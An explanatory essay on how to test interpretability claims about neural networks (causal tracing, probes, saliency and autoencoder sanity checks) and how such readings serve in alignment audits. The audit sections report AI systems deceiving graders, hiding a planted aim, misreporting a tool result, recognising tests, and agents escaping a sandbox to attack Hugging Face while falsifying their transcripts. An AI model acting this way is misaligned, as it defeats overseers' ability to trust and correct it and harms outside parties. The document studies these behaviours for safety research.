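In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and located each of 652 facts by a form of denoising called causal tracing. They first added random noise to the subject of a sentence. In their example, "The Space Needle is in the city of", this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original states a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned.

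Separately, they used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at the layers where restoring the hidden state had the largest effect.

At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at -0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

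ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. They therefore also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, and the results varied more. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. These results come from short English sentences and models that are fairly small by current standards, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption.

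Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, in which an edit works by opening a normally unused path, as in their three-unit network. On either account, being able to overwrite a fact at one place in a model doesn't show that the fact passes through that place in a normal run.

The same problem arises in reverse when researchers use a successful edit to show that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch took a language model with 1,024 attention heads and trained a probe on each to distinguish truthful from false answers. Steering the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made the model more truthful, and steering random sets of 16 heads helped much less. Many researchers would accept this as good evidence that the 16 heads represent truthfulness.

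But steering with a difference of averages may be a poor test of what a head can do. Wang and Veitch next trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at the selected heads now worked about as well as edits trained across all the heads, and edits at random heads often did too. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

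An edit trained in this way can teach the model something new, so its success at other heads doesn't prove that the selected heads have no special role in normal use. The selected heads were slightly better than random ones at changing how the model scored a fixed set of answers. But if an edit works at so many unrelated places, its success at one of them is very little evidence of where the model represents truthfulness.

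### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level, association, is about whether two things occur together. The next, intervention, is about whether changing one thing changes the other, usually on average over a set of prompts. The highest, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

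| Evidence about refusal | What it supports | What it does not yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer | Refusal is readable there | The model uses that layer to refuse |
| Ablation or patching changes how often the model refuses | The component affects refusal on prompts like those tested | It is the only mechanism, or it will work against new kinds of attack |
| Steering makes refusals more common | A researcher can use the direction to control refusal | The model represents refusal along that direction |
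| A change makes the model refuse one particular harmful request | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other requests |

The second row is where papers most easily claim too much, because several circuits could produce the same behaviour. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the share of papers that overclaim may be smaller.

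They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. For a neural network, this seems too pessimistic in one respect. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and no drug, but a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a component. She still has to decide what else to hold fixed. In the example with the backup, removing the main unit has an effect of 0 if the backup is free to respond and 1 if she holds the backup at 0. Both results are correct, so a claim that a component was necessary for the model's answer is incomplete until she says what was held fixed.

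## Test a reading against chance and small changes

Even after careful interventions, a reading may come from the researcher's method and not from the model. The method might give equally sensible results for a network that has learned nothing, or a probe might have learned the labels by itself. Another explanation might fit the same results, or the reading might change when a synonym replaces one word of the prompt. Researchers have a check for each of these problems, and popular methods have done badly on all of them.

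### A network that has learned nothing

The simplest check is to apply the method to a null model, a network of the same design that has learned nothing. If the results look much the same as those from the trained network, they can't depend on what the trained network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, a popular way of explaining image classifiers by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's score for an answer changes as each pixel changes. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map after each step. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong labels,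 and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

The plain gradient maps changed a great deal, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave the same maps however many layers were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using a network or training data. If a method gives the same explanation after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't explain how the scans relate to the right diagnosis.

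Some failures are easy to miss by eye. One method multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values (0, 0, 1, 1), a white shape on a black background. If the gradients are (3, -2, 5, 1) in the trained network and (-1, 4, -2, 3) in a random one, the maps are (0, 0, 5, 1) and (0, 0, -2, 3). The shape is visible in both because the black pixels are 0, and anything multiplied by 0 is 0. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in maps of this kind after randomising several blocks of layers, although the signed values were no longer related to the original ones.

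A method may also fail the check partly because of the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

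Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's hidden state into learned features, have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and spread. For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 features, then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones that made the feature fire. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

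In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. They fell to about chance only in a further control, where each word got a fresh list of random numbers every time it appeared. These are some of the features from the largest model:

| Network | What the feature responds to, according to its explanation | Score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers used as identifiers or references | 0.957 | 0.414 |
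| Random weights, layer 16 | The word "record" | 0.969 | 0.001 |
| Random weights, layer 28 | The "&" sign | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fresh noise for each word, layer 28 | Punctuation and function words | 0.435 | 0.471 |

In the two random examples, the network had kept the trained model's stored list for each token. Random layers scramble that list consistently, so "record" still produces a recognisable pattern several layers later. An autoencoder can find the pattern and a language model can easily explain it, even though the network has learned nothing about records.

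The last column measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, and it is close to 0 for a feature that fires on only one token. This spread grew with depth in the trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in the random ones. The noise control also had a high spread, so a high spread alone doesn't show that features are abstract. But only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

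Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. The problem was less severe in the smallest models, where random weights gave noticeably lower scores than trained ones. Researchers who report an average score should therefore also report the score for a copy of the same model with random weights.

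### Random labels for a probe

To test a probe, a researcher can keep the trained model and randomise the labels. Suppose a probe identifies each word's part of speech. It may succeed because the model represents the word's role in the sentence, or because the hidden state only identifies the word and the probe has memorised that, for example, "walk" is a verb. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because most of their words were in the probe's training data.

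Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a label at random. "Walk" might become a preposition, and would then be one wherever it occurs. Knowing the grammar of a sentence is no help with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and calculates

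selectivity = accuracy on real labels - accuracy on random labels

If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 per cent on the random ones, its selectivity is 5 points. The probe is so good at memorising that it could have got most of its 90 per cent by learning a label for each word, so that score is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. The 5 points don't measure how much grammar the model represents. If the probe had scored 50 per cent on the random labels, its selectivity would be 40 points and memorising would be a much less likely explanation.

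Hewitt and Liang's real margins, for the first layer of a 2018 language model called ELMo, varied about as much as that:

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Which word each word depends on, 1,000 hidden neurons | 92.3% | 93.0% | -0.7 |

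The three probes for part of speech are almost equally accurate on the real labels. The results on random labels show that the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons can memorise nearly anything, so a researcher learns more from the simpler probes. In the last row, the probe did slightly better on made-up structure than on real grammar. The best layer also depends on the measure used. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

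Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gave each word in its data a random part of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. If this accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should not depend on the model. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or just that the model's hidden states make it easy to tell words apart.

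### More than one explanation that fits

More than one reading may pass these checks. In network A, the small network that computes XOR by counting its inputs, h2 is the amount by which the count exceeds one. A researcher could equally well read h2 as a signal that both inputs are on. The two readings imply the same hidden states and outputs on the four test inputs, even when values are copied between runs on those inputs, so these tests can't separate them. The input (2, 0) can, because h2 is then 1 although only one input is on.

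Rival explanations can also differ about which parts produce the output. In the earlier example of a main unit and its backup, the output is 1 whichever of the two a researcher switches off. A circuit containing only the main unit and one containing only the backup would therefore both pass a test that switches off everything outside the circuit, although the backup contributes nothing in a normal run.

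In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations of one small network that all passed the usual tests. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva summarise this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. The finding affects both researchers who guess the algorithm and then look for it in the network and those who isolate a circuit and then interpret it.

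One reply is that several descriptions can be true at different levels. A pocket calculator can be described as adding numbers or as switching voltages, and both descriptions are true. Likewise, Network A both computes XOR and subtracts twice the excess from a count. Sun and Toneva accept something like this, since they define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction. To choose between explanations, Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard of faithfulness and preferring the most concise explanation that meets it.

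The reply is right about those cases but doesn't cover the others. "Excess over one" and "both on" describe the same unit at the same level, but they imply different outputs for (2, 0). The main unit and its backup can't both have produced the answer in a normal run. Choosing the shorter explanation doesn't help much here, because brevity is no evidence of what the network will do with an untried input.

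Sun and Toneva ask the easier question of whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two readings of h2 are equivalent as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but not once (2, 0) is allowed, because network A then fits only one of them.

To test this on real models, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't belong to the circuit for the task, so that a variant should have the same interpretation as the original. They then check whether a model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of hidden states into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. Each round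 has two comparisons, one starting from each model. If the variant wins s comparisons in n rounds, then

congruity = 1 - |s/n - 1|

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the variant wins 100 of them, the congruity is 1, and if it wins 180, the congruity is 0.2.

They first measured congruity between networks whose interpretations they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six procedures sort the list first, and the other two count to find duplicates. They used 100 networks for each procedure. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. It therefore seems to reflect how similar two procedures are, as well as whether they are the same.

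They also compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, a researcher could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times larger.

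But it has to start from a circuit that someone has already found, so any mistake about which parts belong to the circuit carries over. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. High congruity between two models wouldn't show that anyone had interpreted either correctly.

### Swap a word for its synonym

The last check is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the reading stays the same. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) did this for sparse autoencoders and for transcoders, which imitate an MLP's output.

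They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked an ambiguous word in each, and changed the words before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the text. They recorded the hidden state at the chosen word for every version and drew a box around the results, so that each number in the hidden state had a lowest and a highest value. Then they searched the box for the state that changed the 20 most active features the most. If A and B are the sets of features before and after, the overlap between them is

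J = (number of features in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

If 10 of the 20 features survive, J is 10/30, or 0.33. This is how the autoencoders did in the layer where the overlap was lowest:

| Model | Parameters | One synonym | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 billion | 0.37 | 0.12 |
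| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym leaves 8 or 9 of the 20 dominant features in place in GPT-2's autoencoder, and about 15 in Gemma 2 2B. Rephrasing leaves only about 2 in GPT-2's autoencoder. Their claim that even minor changes flip the dominant features in all five model families is therefore fair for GPT-2's autoencoder but too strong for Gemma 2 2B. The falls of 73 and 95 per cent that they highlight are also from GPT-2, the worst result among the nine autoencoders and transcoders they tested.

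Their most alarming example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology, including one for mould and one for cell processes. They allowed changes such as "somebody" for "someone", searched the resulting box of internal states, and found one in which none of the four was still in the top eight. An auditor relying on those features might have let the request through.

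However, the search covers the whole box, and most states in a box don't correspond to any sentence. Ladner and Althoff have shown that a state near the original hides the biology, but they haven't shown that a user can produce that state by typing "somebody". The example is a reason to distrust a safety filter built on a few features, but it is weaker evidence that a simple rewording would get past the filter.

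The model may also be unstable. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of the paraphrases. When the prediction changes, an accurate reading should change too. Stability also isn't enough to show that a reading is accurate, because an autoencoder that returned the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1.

### What a certified bound covers

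Ladner and Althoff therefore also ask how far the autoencoder can depart from the model anywhere in the box. For a hidden state h and its reconstruction SAE(h), they look for the smallest δ such that

largest error in any one number of h - SAE(h) ≤ δ, for every h in the box

A search for bad cases can only show that δ is at least some value, because it may miss a worse one. An upper limit requires a calculation that covers every state in the box at once.

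Suppose the hidden state is a single number h between 0 and 2, and the second network reconstructs it as relu(h - 0.5) + 0.5. The largest error is 0.5, at h = 0. A search that tries h = 0.1 gets 0.5 back, an error of 0.4. An upper limit can be calculated from the ranges alone. The reconstruction must lie between 0.5 and 2, so the error can't be larger than 2. This limit is guaranteed but loose, because the calculation doesn't account for h and its reconstruction rising together. Ladner and Althoff's program tracks such relationships, which makes its limits tighter, but it still overestimates.

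In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper limits on the error were 0.055 and 0.225 for swapping in one synonym, and 0.187 and 1.935 for rephrasing. Errors grew in later layers of all the models. In GPT-2, the lower limit rose along with the upper one, so loose calculation can't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers may be too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully.

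The researchers improved the results by retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder on whole boxes of states, which cut the certified limit by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Yet only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to survive every change in the box, which the researchers attribute to GPT-2's own instability. They also point out that an accurate autoencoder may still have no feature for something unsafe, so nobody reading the features would see it.

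Each guarantee covers one layer and the neighbourhood of one sentence, in models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. To certify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every state leaving one block of layers falls inside the box they have checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the smallest of the five models, their boxes are about five times too small.

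## Use readings in an audit

An audit is a search for unwanted aims or behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Auditors can use readings that would fail as explanations. A description of a hidden state that gets many details wrong may still show them where to look, as long as they can check what they find another way. To measure how much such readings help, researchers plant a known fault in a model.

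### A model that tries to please its grader

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and set up a game in which teams investigated it without knowing the aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the natural language autoencoders, used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and describe how it was trained. Its aim was to please the reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The trainers first gave the model invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences said to be shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

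An investigator who notices that the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only one of its odd behaviours. To win, she has to establish that the model has learned that these behaviours exploit errors in reward models.

AI agents have also played the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

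According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work depended on access to the training data. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one that was not. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. This is a serious limit in practice, because the auditors of a real model don't know which documents matter.

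### Auditors that read descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes hidden states in sentences, on general text without the invented documents. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the game. They compared its win rates with different tools:

| Training data the agent could search | With a sparse autoencoder | With a natural language autoencoder |
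|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Agents could find the hidden aim |
| All of it | No reliable gain | More wins than without it |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No reliable gain | No gain, because searching was already enough |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read descriptions of the hidden states across the reply. Some descriptions gave "known reward model biases" as the reason for the chocolate. Agents that could search only the first stage did better than agents that could search everything. Those that could search everything assumed the fault came from the later stages and spent most of their time there.

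This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal something the model conceals, but the researchers had help that a real auditor would lack. They read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not reward models. The team read its ordinary Claude models at that depth, so an auditor who did the same would probably have missed the model's aim.

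The new win rates are also not comparable with the 13 and 42 per cent, because the auditor, its software and the grading had all changed. The earlier grader had given too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so the team added a clause to its instructions. That seems fair, but it favours the kind of tool they were testing. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the 47 habits.

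One planted aim is a small sample. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools. Tools that read a model's insides sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and return its replies. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were also easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, so the game with the Oxford study may be an easier case.

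### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Auditors of a model about to be released are looking for faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the tools of its audit. Overall, the audit found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor but was better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described what natural language autoencoders had contributed to the audit.

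Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" didn't seem to cause the switch, since the descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever named any other.

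The model seemed to have inferred that the user was really a foreigner. This suggested that someone had prepared training examples badly, by translating foreign prompts into English but leaving the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to infer the user's native language from hints and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found exactly such examples.

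The second finding began with an automated test of behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on its own result. Attribution graphs supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for 92 when the model wrote the answer.

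It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive the user. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model wrote the wrong report, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. The graphs confirm where the number came from, but they don't test that conclusion, which depends on where a few words occur in descriptions that often contain false statements.

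The Russian case is the stronger of the two because the final evidence was a set of files that anyone at the company could open. But finding faulty examples doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Someone would have to train the model without them and see whether the Russian replies stopped.

An audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a more worrying reading. The model was told to write a program without macros, a kind of shorthand for code. It used one anyway and added a line at the top of the program saying it had not. The model did not explain this in its written output. The descriptions referred to a presumed grader and presented the line as a way to mislead that grader. The false line is visible in the program, so only the motive comes from the reading.

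### Does the model think it is being tested?

An audit can mislead if the model behaves well because it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model at a fictional company learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript it never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But a description of its hidden state included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

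That reading is about what the model believed, so there is no file or calculation to check it against. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because it may work out that the scenario looks artificial only when asked, and it may not answer honestly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the reading rises and falls when the model's belief that it is being tested ought to. They took 50 random tokens from the model's reply in each transcript, had a grader look for references to a test in the descriptions, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the grader found at least one. They then compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested, and rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

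All three comparisons went roughly as expected. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming work, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations it flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering moved the rate in the right direction on all six evaluations where the team tried both directions. Rewording the evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

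Because one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the measure is very sensitive to the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of descriptions, independently of each other, it would flag 1 - 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The low rate on programming work shows that errors are much rarer than that, at least on such transcripts. But the sample had only 50 programming transcripts, so the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, and an evaluation with a rate just above 5 per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

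The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did, apparently because it samples 50 random tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long, and these rarely include the one short passage where the model mentions the test. Even the tokens next to such a passage showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes something.

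The three comparisons support the claim that the autoencoder picks up something related to testing, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. If researchers add a direction for "this is a test" to a hidden state and the description then mentions a test, the autoencoder has recovered what they added. A description such as "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known set of science questions, may mean that the model recognises the format without drawing any conclusion about who is watching.

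### Remove the suspicion and run the test again

Auditors can also check whether such a representation affects behaviour. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an example from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never took the harmful action, but its output mentioned a suspected test in more than 80 of them. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from directions associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of runs, although most settings gave between 0 and 5. Steering with random directions had no such effect. The previous model had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of runs without any steering.

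The effect was smaller with Opus 4.6. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, and little change elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case the steering removed a safeguard that would also work in real use. Thezvi says it should not be very hard to test which explanation is right.

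The two accounts also differ on how that steering affected the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that the steering mostly reduced what the model said about being tested and had little effect on unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed transcripts from the same audit with their autoencoder and found that both fell in the three of nine evaluations with enough of either to measure. Without a ground truth, it is hard to tell which measure is wrong.

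The Jacobian lens, which lists the words a hidden state disposes the model to say, gave similar results in Anthropic's alignment tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens when the model's output contained nothing of the kind. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These words are good leads, but the researchers knew what was wrong with the last two models. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick out "secretly" from long lists of other words.

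Another remedy is to make the tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code of real deployments. Its tests for cheating on programming tasks then passed for real use more often, scoring 32.8 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent. The tested models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about those models, but most of the tests were still recognisable.

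### Ten thousand alarms

In an audit, people read a few transcripts that already look odd. A developer might also want a detector to watch everything a model does, and then the rarity of bad cases becomes a problem. Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A million transcripts contain 100 bad ones, of which the detector finds 95. It also flags 1 per cent of the remaining 999,900, which is 9,999. That makes 10,094 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them is real:

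0.95 × 100 / (0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900) = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

If someone spends ten minutes on each alarm, she needs about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to find the 95. The same detector does much better where bad cases are common:

| Bad transcripts | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
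| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

An auditor who starts from transcripts that already look suspicious is nearer the bottom of this table, which is one reason rather unreliable readings could still be useful for Opus 4.6. For monitoring, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, the detector can flag only about 1 good transcript in 10,500 if half its alarms are to be real.

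A second detector with the same error rates, making its mistakes independently, would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But detectors that read the same hidden states are unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, two detectors of evaluation awareness might both wrongly flag a conversation about designing tests. Checking something else, such as whether files have changed, would probably remove more of the false alarms.

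A probe may use little enough compute to run on every token, but a natural language autoencoder uses too much for that, so it is better suited to the second look.

### The evidence after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used a message board they were not supposed to have, and some 700 of them joined the attack, so the investigators did not have to search for rare cases. They knew that something had gone badly wrong and had to find out how and why.

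Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

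METR's account of its evidence is about these written records. Henry reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in its 91 pages or in OpenAI's own report. Investigators can usually recompute a model's hidden states by running it again on a saved transcript, but they need the model itself to do this.

Relying on transcripts was risky here because the agents had tried to falsify them. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some faked results. All the fakes it found were small, obvious trial attempts, but it could not rule out more convincing ones, and its automated search had missed some cases the investigators knew about.

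There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the other 5 per cent of the attackers ran on. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that it lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

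Henry concludes that the model only seemed unreadable because nobody read it. He is right that a reading of hidden states would have been evidence the agents could not edit so easily, but reading their written reasoning in time would have been a simpler remedy. That reasoning already showed agents joining the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI says, in a passage Henry quotes, that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Many of the transcripts were also millions of tokens long, far too long for a natural language autoencoder to describe every hidden state.

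Hidden states might have been more useful for explaining how training produced this behaviour, a question the investigation left out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Russian replies are a small example of readings helping with this kind of problem. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the developer would have to keep the model available for that long.

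### What to put in an audit report

People outside the company can judge an audit only if they can work out what it would have missed. The audit report should therefore state which version of the model the auditors read, at which layer, on which transcripts, and how they chose the tokens. These details can change the result. The Russian replies came from early versions of Opus 4.6. In the game with the planted aim, the same method found the aim at one layer and missed it at another.

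The report should also name the check that each finding passed. "Confirmed by independent methods" could mean that someone found the faulty training examples, or only that a score moved in the expected direction. The auditors should separate any reading about a motive or belief from the behaviour that anyone can see.

The report should also list the cases they did not cover. These might include long transcripts, languages nobody tested, or information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model may be unable to name the trigger, so a method that produces descriptions could miss it.

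A finding of no misbehaviour needs the most explanation. If auditors see none in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 trials. These limits apply only to the conditions tested. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of its 100 scenarios, but in up to 9 per cent of runs after researchers suppressed its suspicion of being tested.

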